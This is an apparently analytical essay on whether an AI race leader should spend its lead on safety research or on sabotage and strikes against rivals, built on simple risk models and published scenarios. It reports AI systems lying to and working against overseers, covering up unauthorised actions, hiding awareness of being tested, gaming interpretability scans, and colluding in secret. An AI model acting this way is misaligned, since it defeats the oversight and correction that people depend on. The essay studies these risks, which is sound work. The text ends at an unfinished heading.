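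Experts on China don't entirely agree about this. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan and David Edelman both call the idea of a race an oversimplification. But Edelman adds that China has a political and economic imperative that revolves around a race, and that in America the idea seems more like an after-the-fact justification for policies.

If the United States stopped advancing its AI, Chinese companies would soon pass it, whether Beijing wanted superintelligence or only better factories. China's intentions therefore matter less than its progress in deciding whether to abstain, and Aschenbrenner's reply is a strong argument against one country stopping alone.

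It is weaker against the critics he is answering, because they want everyone to stop. Katzke and Futerman agree that each country should race if it is sure the other will. Tegmark goes further and argues that if nobody can control AGI, America loses whether it or China finishes first, so racing gives it no protection. To be safe, America would have to prevent China from finishing. Refusing to race therefore leads back to an agreement or, if China refuses one, to the kind of coercion the critics hoped to avoid. Katzke and Futerman think enforcement would rarely be necessary, since no informed government would want to build something so dangerous. But Brose and Trump are evidence that informed people can disagree about that.

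Pursuing a lead may also make an agreement harder to reach. Chan told The News International that the link between chip controls and safety has made China reluctant to discuss either separately.

### Losing control and losing to a rival

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the two camps' disagreement with an example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will then build it, despite the danger to everyone.

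More generally, let c be the chance of losing control, q the chance that the rival builds superintelligence if the leader holds back, and b how bad that would be compared with losing control, on a scale from 0 to 1. The leader should hold back if

c > q × b.

In the example, America should hold back if a Chinese superintelligence would be less than half as bad as losing control of its own. If the chance of losing control were 30 percent, it should hold back even if the two outcomes were equally bad. An agreement with good inspections would reduce q. If q fell from 20 percent to 5, America could hold back at the original 10 percent risk, however much it feared China.

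Trump puts c at roughly zero. Brose takes it more seriously but thinks care can keep it low enough, and he considers defeat by China close to the worst thing that could happen. Tegmark thinks c is very high if AGI arrives soon. *China won't win the AI race* describes the race, for people who expect to lose control, as a competition for "the privilege of killing everyone". One reader of *The Hopium Wars* guessed that Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at 50 to 75 percent if nobody acts to prevent it, and of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 25 percent. Someone with those numbers would find Amodei's strategy reasonable and Tegmark's reckless.

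The inequality leaves out the danger of war, which would count against racing even if c were zero. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* argues that trying to win would be a major blunder even if an American superintelligence were sure to stay docile and in the right hands. It asks Americans to imagine that China were ahead.

Evidence can narrow the range for c, since researchers can study how current models misbehave and whether control methods keep working as models improve. It helps less with b, which depends on what the Chinese government would do with a power no government has ever had.

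Both camps also treat the question of how many months to delay as all or nothing. The value of a pause depends on how much each month of delay lowers the chance of losing control and how much it raises the chance of being overtaken. When a country is eight months ahead, the first month of delay adds much less to the danger of being overtaken than the eighth. Refusing to slow down at all is right only if even that first month does more harm than good.

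## Whether safety work and decisive action use up the same months

Safety work and decisive action compete for the same months mostly when the action needs an AI that the leader can trust, as a pivotal act does. An embargo or an air strike doesn't need one, so officials can prepare it while researchers are still testing the models.

### An action that has to wait for a trusted AI

Let s be the months of safety work, a the months it takes to prepare and carry out the action, and r the reserve. If the action needs a trusted AI, these come one after another and have to fit into the lead L:

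s + a + r ≤ L.

If the leader is 12 months ahead, the action takes 5 months and the reserve is 2, then 5 months are left for safety work. These figures, like the others in this arithmetic, are illustrative, and nobody has a good estimate of a. Yudkowsky's requirement for a pivotal act is the same calculation without a reserve. With today's American lead of six to nine months over China, the same action and reserve would leave at most two months for safety work. With a six-month lead, the United States would be a month short even if it did no safety work.

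The leader can't choose s freely. If the AI needs eight months of checking before anyone should trust it with the action, the leader in the example is three months short. The leader probably can't speed up the action much, because its length depends partly on the rival's defences. Giving up the whole reserve would cover two of the three months, and the leader would have to cut the third from the checking. Safety work is also the easiest item to cut, because it has no obvious end point, while an attack that stops halfway may achieve nothing.

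The amount of checking an AI needs depends on what it will do. A system that looks for flaws in a rival's software while people approve each attack needs less checking than one that designs weapons or acts alone. A leader could therefore shorten s by choosing a more modest action, but the rival would be more likely to recover from it.

### An action that can run alongside

Chip controls, air strikes and sabotage by an intelligence agency can share the same calendar months with safety work. They compete with it for compute, staff and the attention of the people in charge instead. If the action takes a share f of the resources that safety work would otherwise have had, the leader gets the equivalent of

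s = L − r − f × a

months of safety work at full strength. With f at 40 percent and the other figures as before, that is 12 − 2 − 2 = 8 months instead of 5.

For an embargo, f is probably close to zero, because trade officials don't do alignment research. It would be larger for a campaign of cyberattacks, because the chips that run the attacking agents could be running safety experiments, and the security experts who plan the attacks could be protecting the leader's own weights. Political leaders' attention may be the hardest thing to share. A president confronting China has little time to judge whether ambiguous test results justify another month's delay, and may not want to hear that they do.

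### Acting first to gain time

Under Plan B, sabotage comes first and adds D months to the time for safety. A real campaign takes time, though, and may fail. Suppose it uses up a months of the lead and has a probability q of adding those D months. The expected time for safety is then L − r − a + qD, compared with L − r if the leader leaves its rival alone. Acting first gives more time only if

qD > a.

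If the action costs 5 months and would add 12, q has to be more than 5/12, or about 0.42.

Failure could also do more than waste the five months. If a failed attack provokes retaliation that costs the leader another M months, the condition becomes

q > (a + M)/(D + M).

With M at 4 months, q must exceed 9/16, or about 0.56, so even a campaign that would double a one-year lead must be more likely than not to work. An action that runs alongside safety work can have a much lower chance of success. If it uses up the equivalent of only 2 months, q must exceed about 0.17 without retaliation and 0.38 with it. This favours measures such as chip controls, which take little from safety work.

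Expected months alone are a poor guide. In the example, a leader that leaves its rival alone has 10 months for safety. A leader that attacks has 17 if the attack works, and 1 if it fails and the rival retaliates. When q, the chance that the attack works, is 0.56, the averages are about the same. But if making the AI safe takes eight months, waiting always leaves enough time, while attacking carries a 44 percent chance of running out. If it takes 15 months, only a successful attack leaves enough time. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy should therefore be much less willing to gamble than someone who thinks it is very hard, even if they agree about everything else. Each extra month may also add less safety than the one before, which would make the gamble even less attractive.

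The calculation also leaves out the harm a war would do to people, since M measures retaliation only in lost time. It doesn't include the loss of legitimacy and trust that Critch warned of either, and that loss could make an agreement impossible. An agreement like Plan A might last about seven years on average, so an attack that lowered the chance of one by only five percentage points would lose more than four months in expectation, about as much as the retaliation in the example.

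### When the rival also chooses how careful to be

We have so far assumed that the rival moves at a fixed speed. In reality it also decides how many precautions to take, depending on how far behind it is and how much it minds losing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of these choices. Economists still draw on it, for example in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026).

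In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety p between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − p, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability p and causes a disaster with probability 1 − p. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters compared with skipping precautions.

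The teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, in which none can do better by changing only its own level of safety. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety p, the second team has to cut its own safety below p − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under p − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect p(1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as

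p(1 − e) ≥ p − Δ, which means p ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose complete precautions would delay a team by a year compared with none, and the leader is six months ahead, so Δ is 0.5. If the rival's enmity, e, is 1, the leader can spend exactly its six months on safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e is 0.5, the leader can take the full year's worth of precautions with the same lead, because the rival would rather see a safe AI in the leader's hands than accept at least a 50 percent risk of disaster to win. Halving the rival's enmity gives the leader as much extra safety as doubling its lead.

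If two teams are level, the model predicts that neither will take precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were level in late November, and people inside the companies describe strong pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on a petition whose signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted that no laboratory could slow down alone. But these companies still test their AI systems and sometimes restrict them, so customers, regulators and the convictions of their staff must matter in ways the model leaves out.

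What the teams know also affects the danger. With μ = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, close races are the dangerous ones, because a leader that knows it is barely ahead drops most of its precautions. Publishing measurements of who is ahead could therefore increase the danger. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can interfere with building trust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that are trying to pace themselves. Secrecy does harm in that model because a company's internal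 progress becomes visible only after a delay. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a company can build before its competitor responds, and the more tempting it is to break the arrangement.

For the choice between safety work and decisive action, the 2013 model's most important omission is that nobody can attack anyone. The model can still show roughly what an attack would do. Suppose the leader that is six months ahead of a rival with e = 0.5, a lead long enough for complete safety, uses sabotage to extend it to nine months. If the attack convinces the rival that losing would be as bad as a disaster, Δ/e falls from 1 to 0.75, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 25 percent. If the rival had been that hostile all along, the same sabotage would have cut the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 25. So an attack makes more sense against a rival that already considers defeat intolerable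 than against one that could tolerate it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that governments could come to see defeat as intolerable, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

A rival might also attack first. In an ordinary investment race, a company that lets a competitor move first is safe from that competitor's mistakes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that waiting gives no such protection when one mistake can ruin everybody. A follower that considers the leader careless therefore has a reason to interfere, even if it has no hope of winning.

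The 2013 model leaves out time and luck as well. The leader never gets to pause, learn something and decide again, and the most capable team wins with certainty when capabilities are public. Roussel and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, when both sides pause, the leader wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its advantage in capability and σ measures how uncertain the technology is. If its advantage is equal to σ, it wins only 73 percent of the time. That is a good reason to keep a reserve.

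### Karnofsky's careful company

In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagined a company called Magma that could, within a year, build AI powerful enough to transform society. Magma would have between six months and two years to make that AI safe before anyone else was likely to deploy something similar.

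Magma may cause a catastrophe if it deploys its AI (Karnofsky calls this action risk), but if it refuses to build such an AI, a less careful developer may cause one instead (inaction risk). He thinks Magma's main goal should be to lower the risk from less careful developers while keeping its own systems safe, so it needs its lead for both.

Most of what Karnofsky wants Magma to do about other developers requires a safe AI. It could find and repair security flaws, watch for signs of dangerous activity, and compete economically with misaligned systems so that those systems gain less influence. It could also do alignment research for Magma to share with competitors, or design inspections that reveal risky behaviour without exposing trade secrets. The most forceful option is to help a government enforce rules on AI, including by military means, which Karnofsky says raises many concerns of its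 own.

Karnofsky expects there could be many rounds of safety work and action, whereas the budget arithmetic assumes that all of this action has to wait until the safety work is done. Magma makes a moderately capable system safe and uses it to strengthen the world's defences. This holds off the danger for a while, which gives Magma time to build a better system that is also safe. Each action then needs only as much trust as the current system warrants, and may win back some of the months it used. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview was a small version of such a round.

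The rounds work only if Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, stay at least as powerful as the unsafe systems others deploy. Magma therefore has to keep improving its AI, and this requires compute and staff that safety work and decisive action also need.

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky still divides the task into making powerful AI safe and then keeping others from deploying dangerous AI, but he prefers not to think of the second part as a pivotal act. He hopes that careful developers will outnumber careless ones and slow or stop them through standards, monitoring and better alignment methods. A careful company several months ahead could have its AI do huge amounts of alignment research, and a small lead might grow into a large one. He also thinks the United States could impose standards on other countries without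 a treaty, using methods from sanctions to cyberwarfare and beyond. It could use some of those methods before there is a trusted AI.

Karnofsky discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic, which may affect his views on how much good a careful company can do. His hopes also depend on safe systems being able to defend against misaligned ones. If a few misaligned systems could do catastrophic damage even when safe ones greatly outnumbered them, gradual rounds would fail and the leader would again need something decisive. He considers this plausible but doesn't expect it.

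*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an informal plan from 2025, uses the same fictional company, Magma, and describes the competition for resources more directly. Magma has to divide its effort between making its own AI safe, reducing the danger from other developers, and getting more capable AI to help with both. The plan recommends that Magma build more capable AI as fast as possible at first, slowing by less than about 5 percent for safety, until AI makes AI software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. Until then, most safety work should prepare for later. Slowing down is likely to be worthwhile at some point after that.

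Anthropic may already have passed the plan's threshold, which corresponds to overall progress about 1.5 times as fast as before. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is above that, though the low end of its range isn't. Once the threshold is reached, Magma could hand its research over to trustworthy AI systems or join other developers in a pause. If it could do neither, it could slow down alone and let the others overtake it, which the plan calls self-destruction. Magma would give up its whole lead in the hope that this sacrifice would make its warning believable.

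### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

The leader has far less time in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a detailed scenario. By September 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI, Agent-4, that makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The company's Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind.

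To protect the lead, American officials have already considered taking data centres from the trailing American companies and giving them to OpenBrain, and they have asked the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. Diplomats have discussed a treaty, but the government prefers to lengthen the lead by itself. When the safety researchers ask to stop using Agent-4, their opponents answer that this would sacrifice the lead unless the United States sabotages DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or gets a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme. The story has two endings, and in each a committee of officials and executives votes 6–4. In one, it votes to carry on, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, it votes to slow down.

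In the slowdown branch, OpenBrain spends the time finding out what is wrong with Agent-4 and replacing it. It brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. Then it builds Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. *AI 2027* describes OpenBrain as having "burned" its lead. In the budget, L was two months, safety work took all of it and there was no reserve. Safer-1 is still misaligned when the lead runs out, though people can see how, and an aligned successor arrives only in January.

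OpenBrain regains its lead because the government acts against its competitors at the same time. In November the president effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI compute rises from 20 to 50 percent, while DeepCent has 10 percent. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow it by about 25 percent. At that rate OpenBrain gains at most one month in every four, so the attacks alone would take at least eight months to recover the two months it spent. Most of the recovery comes from the extra compute. By February OpenBrain is ahead again, and its better AI makes the attacks more effective, slowing China by 40 percent.

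Neither the merger nor the early cyberattacks had to wait for an aligned AI, so action and safety work could happen in the same months. But OpenBrain had already lost some of the people it needed because of the race with China. Earlier in 2027, because the government demanded security clearances, the company sidelined or dismissed some foreigners and some people sympathetic to AI safety, the latter because it feared they would become whistleblowers. By autumn it had only about ten experienced alignment researchers with access to its most secret work.

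The action still takes time from safety work eventually. In February 2028, OpenBrain's latest AI describes three options: hold back and let China pull ahead, race until America can crush China, or make a deal that leaves more time for caution. The president chooses to race. By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, and its researchers disagree about whether it is aligned. Some beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind. OpenBrain's AI turns out to be aligned, but DeepCent's AI isn't and secretly betrays China in a bargain with the American AI. The two AIs present the bargain to the public as a peace treaty.

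AI 2027 presents this branch as the way humans would be most likely to stay in control. It doesn't recommend the branch as a plan, although it says slowing down was the better choice. It also says it is very plausible that nobody would catch a system like Agent-4. The branch is weak evidence that a two-month lead would be enough, because its good outcome requires researchers to build an aligned AI in about three months and American competitors to accept a merger. It does show how a leader could use its whole lead on safety work and still recover, provided it can regain the months some other way.

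The United States has a longer lead over China today than in the scenario, and a similar advantage in compute. But the real American companies are much closer together than in the scenario, where OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a later scenario, reflects this closer race by putting two strong American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain. OpenBrain couldn't then spend two months investigating Agent-4 without losing its lead at home, unless those competitors slowed down too or the government stopped them first.

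## How much safety a month of lead buys

Let R(t) be the chance of a catastrophe if the leader spends t months on safety before it builds AI that people could no longer control. The safety benefit of each month is the amount by which R falls during it. The United States leads China by six to nine months. Spending even that short a lead on safety could do a great deal of good if R falls steeply at first, but would achieve almost nothing if R barely falls for years. In the second case, the leader has more reason to use the time against its rivals.

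Nobody has measured R, though a few people have guessed at parts of it.

### Greenblatt's five plans

The most explicit guesses come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He orders five plans, A to E, by how much political will they need. Plans A, B and C roughly match the AI Futures Project's plans with the same letters.

| Plan | Who has to act | Time for safety work |
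|---|---|---|
| **A** | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| **B** | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| **C** | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| **D** | A small team inside a company | Little |
| **E** | Almost nobody | None |

In Plan C, the company spends its own lead on alignment and then quickly hands its research over to AI systems, which then develop their successors and keep them safe. Greenblatt expects this handover to be "janky". In Plan D, the company as a whole won't slow down, so a small team with limited compute gets what safety research it can out of the AI and prepares for a handover that is at least plausibly safe. In Plan E, there is almost no safety effort to improve, so the useful thing to do is build political will.

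Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. The difference is 68 percentage points, so each of the four steps from E up to A lowers the estimate by 17 points on average.

Lead time explains only part of that. Going from Plan E to Plan D adds people who are trying to make AI safe, but hardly any months of lead. Greenblatt concludes that most work should go into advancing Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies very important. A company that can't extend its lead may still be able to build a more determined safety team.

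Even if time explained the whole difference, we could infer little about the middle of the curve from its two ends. Here are three curves that all start at 75 percent and reach 7 percent after ten years. They are illustrations, and none is Greenblatt's.

| How the risk falls | After 6 months | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points each month: 75 − 0.57t | 72% | 61% | 7% |
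| By the same proportion each month: 75e^(−0.0198t) | 67% | 47% | 7% |
| Fastest at the start: 75 − 9.83 log₂(1 + t) | 47% | 29% | 7% |

Six months of safety work lowers the risk by 3 points on the first curve, 8 on the second and 28 on the third. So someone who accepts both of Greenblatt's figures could still think a six-month delay was nearly pointless or the best option available.

His figures are also judgments. No company has handed its research over to AI systems, so there is no record from which to calculate a success rate. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under much the same Plan A, roughly double Greenblatt's figure for a takeover. The two outcomes aren't identical, but the gap shows how much people's estimates can differ even when they agree on what to do.

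Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, and neither has much of a lead to spend, so their situation is closer to Plan D than to Plan C.

One participant in an online debate about a two-year pause gave a rough estimate for the middle of the curve. The participant put the risk of an AI takeover at about 30 percent and thought that two extra years at the right moment would cut it by perhaps a half or a third. By default, the participant expected developers to have a few months at the critical stage and to put about 7 percent of their effort into safety. With the pause, they would have two years and could put in 70 percent. That is ten times the time and ten times the share of effort, or about a hundred times as much safety work.

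A hundredfold increase in safety work is between six and seven doublings. If the whole increase halves the risk, each doubling lowers it by about a tenth, for example from 30 percent to 27. On these numbers a pause is well worth having, but a leader that only stretched three months into six would reduce the risk by about three percentage points.

### Whether interpretability will be ready in time

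In April 2025, Amodei bet that interpretability would provide a reliable scan of AI models in 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He hoped for a lead of one or two years.

On these figures, a two-year lead would run out before the scan was ready, even with none of it kept in reserve. In the most favourable case, powerful AI arrives at the very end of 2027 and the scan is ready in April 2030, a gap of 27 months. If the AI came in early 2026 and the scan in 2035, the gap would be more than nine years.

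They fit better with Anthropic's 2027 goal of detecting most problems. But that is a target, whereas Amodei would bet on 5 to 10 years. The target is also less demanding, because a scan that catches most problems could miss the one that matters, particularly if a model is hiding it.

Amodei reasonably answers that success isn't all or nothing. Every advance lets researchers see a little more, so a year could be valuable even if it ended with an incomplete scan. AI can also help. Anthropic has already used AI systems to label the concepts it found in its models, and better systems might shorten the ten years considerably.

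However, a developer with a good scan and six months of lead can't simply scan and retrain a model every night until the problems disappear. Amodei compares the scan to a test that the model hasn't seen during training. If developers trained the model directly on the results, it could learn to pass the scan while still having the problems. Even using the results to decide how to change the training gradually leaks information about the test, so he advises against doing this too many times with one model.

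Twenty months after the essay, the field has changed direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was shifting from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving practical safety problems directly. Anthropic's team has made a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

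This practical work has produced a method for describing a model's internal states in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second has to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible, so the description must contain information about the numbers. The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers check them with other methods.

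Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this. In a separate exercise, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, and those with the method did better than those without it.

Other ways of checking models are getting worse at the same time. Developers can often follow a model's reasoning because it writes down its steps, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing them down. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Interpretability researchers therefore have to make progress just to replace what developers are losing. This adds to the value of slowing down, because models can become harder to check as their capabilities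 grow.

Amodei may still be right despite the change of direction, since a useful scan may not require complete understanding. But some Claude models have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and Anthropic's interpretability team now spends much of its time investigating why. A mature scan should have caught more of this beforehand, so the research's reliability has lagged behind its usefulness.

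### What makes a month worth more

The value of a month depends a great deal on whether AI can do the safety research. Until it can, a month of delay allows roughly a month of human work. Once it can, the same month might allow years of work, though probably fewer than the AI's speed would suggest, because people still have to check some of the results.

Suppose AI does most tasks k times as fast as people do, but a fraction h of the work still has to go at human speed. The whole project then speeds up by

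1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

If AI works 50 times as fast as people, but people still have to do a tenth of the work, research goes about 8.5 times as fast as it would without AI. A six-month delay then allows a little over four years' worth of research at the unaided pace. Making the AI ten times faster raises the overall speedup only from 8.5 to 9.8. Reducing the human share to a hundredth, with the original AI, raises it to about 34, and six months is then enough for almost 17 years' worth. Better ways of checking the AI's work may therefore add more research to each month of delay than a faster AI would.

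Checking the research is difficult because it is meant to make AI trustworthy, and the AI doing it may not be trustworthy itself. It is easy to tell whether a program runs faster, but hard to tell whether an argument that some future system will stay honest is sound, and a misaligned AI could put a subtle mistake in it. In the AI Futures Project's plan, as Astral Codex Ten explains it, researchers first use whatever help they can safely get from AI systems to make those systems more trustworthy, and only then rely on them for the main work on alignment, which could amount to tens of billions of researcher-years. The plan allows about ten years for this. A company with a lead of a few months would have to go through the same stages much faster, or skip some.

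The company also shouldn't use up its whole lead before handing over to AI systems, because those systems will need time to build their own successors carefully. If a company is eight months ahead and spends seven months on checks, its AI has one month before competitors catch up and might have to cut the same corners the company was trying not to cut.

A leader can also do more safety work in the same lead by giving safety a larger share of its compute. If the share rises from 7 percent to 70 percent, one month provides as much compute for safety as ten did before. That month will produce less progress than the ten would have if researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. Researchers may also have too few good ideas to use the extra compute. An interview that Reed published in 2026 includes the view that alignment researchers inside AI companies already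 face diminishing returns and would often do more good in government or in independent organisations.

All this seems to favour pausing late, when AI can do all the safety research but is still weak enough to control. People who doubt the value of pauses object that safety researchers learn from new models and their use in the world, so a pause would cut off much of their evidence. This objection is strong against stopping everything but weaker against a limit on general capability, because companies could keep selling and improving products below the limit and researchers could keep studying them. Continuing without a pause could also limit learning, because if AI went from matching human researchers to far surpassing them in a few months, nobody would have time to learn much from each system before the next one arrived.

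### When waiting stops being worth it

Taking extra months can do harm even when the leader has no rival. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

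A month's delay would then result in about 5 million deaths, or 0.06 percent of the people alive. Counting only lives, the delay is worth it if it lowers the risk of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. Even the flattest of the three curves above falls by 0.57 points a month, so a delay would easily meet this threshold if Greenblatt were right about the two ends of the curves.

Bostrom's own model counts years of life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well. If the risk falls at a constant proportional rate λ per year, his assumptions imply that people should wait until it has fallen to

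R = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate today, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent. If safety work halves it every year, the best delay is about two and a half years, by which time the risk has fallen to 3.4 percent. If the risk falls by 10 percent of its value each year, the best delay is only eight months, because waiting achieves so little. If it falls by 1 percent a year, there is no reason to wait. If safety work cut the risk to a tenth every month, the best delay would be a little over two months. Bostrom points out that the best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate.

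For many combinations of assumptions, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This supports saving a lead until late. But he considers only the interests of people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in extinction risk. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

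A country eight months ahead of its rival would be overtaken if it waited two and a half years. If the risk halved every year, waiting eight months would reduce it from 20 percent to about 13. This would be a large benefit, but the risk would still be far above the 3.4 percent that the country could reach if nobody were behind it.

### Whether present methods would work with more time

Some researchers doubt that developers can align superintelligence by improving today's methods, however many months they have. One participant in online debates guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done very well and at the right time, would reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 50 percent to 5 percent. Another said they had never heard a remotely realistic story in which things turned out well without an agreement not to build superintelligence for quite a while. Kokotajlo, whose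 view is somewhere in between, told 80,000 Hours that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that on the present course there won't be enough.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a forum post from October 2025, says that people who expect a race to end catastrophically tend to work on stopping it, while those who think a little safety effort may be enough, or is at least easier to get than an international slowdown, tend to work on making the race go well. Its writer had spent three and a half years on alignment research and was leaving to help stop the race because they thought too little time was left.

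Some of the beliefs that divide them come up in the discussion under the post. One disagreement is about corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Pessimists expect corrigibility to become harder to preserve as AI gets more capable. Optimists reply that current models seem to understand it reasonably well, and that developers could stop increasing capability before it broke down. Another disagreement is about whether AI could suddenly improve itself enormously. If it could, developers might never get to study a system that was dangerous enough to be informative but still weak enough to control.

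Experiments on current models can only partly settle this. According to the plans for Resolution, a research programme that Reed's page also describes, such experiments can only test systems less capable than a superintelligence. Its researchers plan to add mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce difficulties that arise only above human level. They might find, for example, that one family of methods works and another fails. A leader could use such results to judge whether more months of its present research would be worthwhile.

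Another forum essay, *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, measures alignment against the Apollo programme, which cost about $200 billion in today's money. If alignment were a problem of that size, the world could easily afford to solve it. If there were clear evidence that it was far harder, or impossible, a pause before AGI would be the only rational course. Apollo also took eight years from President Kennedy's announcement to the first landing, even with lavish US spending. An alignment problem of the same size would fit into Plan A's ten years, but it would fit into Plan C's nine months only if AI did most of the alignment work.

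Two people can also agree on the overall risk of catastrophe but disagree about how much an extra month would reduce it. Suppose both put the risk at 50 percent. The first gives even odds to alignment being easy enough that developers will succeed without extra time and to it being impossible whatever they try, so this person thinks a delay of any length is useless. The second thinks alignment is hard but solvable and that developers currently have about half the time they need, so every extra month helps. Survey researchers usually ask experts only how likely a catastrophe is, and the answers can't distinguish between these two views.

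In the online debate, a supporter of the AI Futures Project's Plan A said the group was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected on how the chance of successful alignment changes with the years of lead spent on it. The supporter expected substantial gains from going from no lead to years or decades. No results appear to have been published. The survey would collect only opinions, but it could show whether experts expect most of the benefit in the first six months or only after several years.

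Pessimists also want time, but for different purposes. Some would like to wait until people have become more intelligent, through genetic or other enhancement, or until researchers can run human minds as software. One rough guess is that the software route would take three to five years even with powerful AI and an enormous budget, which is several times longer than the current American lead over China. Someone who thinks safety depends on such a breakthrough has little use for an eight-month lead, except as a means of getting an agreement or stopping everyone else.

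## How fast a lead shrinks while it is being used

If American companies stopped improving their models for six months, Chinese developers would keep improving theirs but would have no new American models and methods to learn from, so the lead might shrink by much less than six months. It might also disappear in a day if a spy copied the right files.

### What a six-month pause costs

If the follower progresses at v times the leader's normal speed while the leader pauses, a pause of t months shortens the lead by v × t months. The lead shrinks by exactly the length of the pause only if v is 1.

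The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a lower figure. It puts the American lead in raw capability at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. China would then cover four to eight months of American progress in twelve months, so v is between one third and two thirds. At that rate, a six-month pause would shrink the lead by two to four months. Going at half speed for a year would shrink it by about the same amount, provided the progress that China borrows slows in proportion.

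Mozilla's doubling times, 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones, give a much higher v. If open developers kept up their pace after the closed ones stopped, v would be 5.5/3.9, or about 1.4, and a six-month pause would shrink the lead by eight and a half months, about the whole lead. But Mozilla measured that pace while closed models were still advancing, so the lead would probably shrink by less.

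A lead can also shrink when nobody is using it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the U.S. lead over China has narrowed from an estimated 12 to 14 months to two or three. Most current estimates of the lead are larger, but if this one is even roughly right, the United States lost most of a year's lead without slowing down to do safety work.

### Copying and theft

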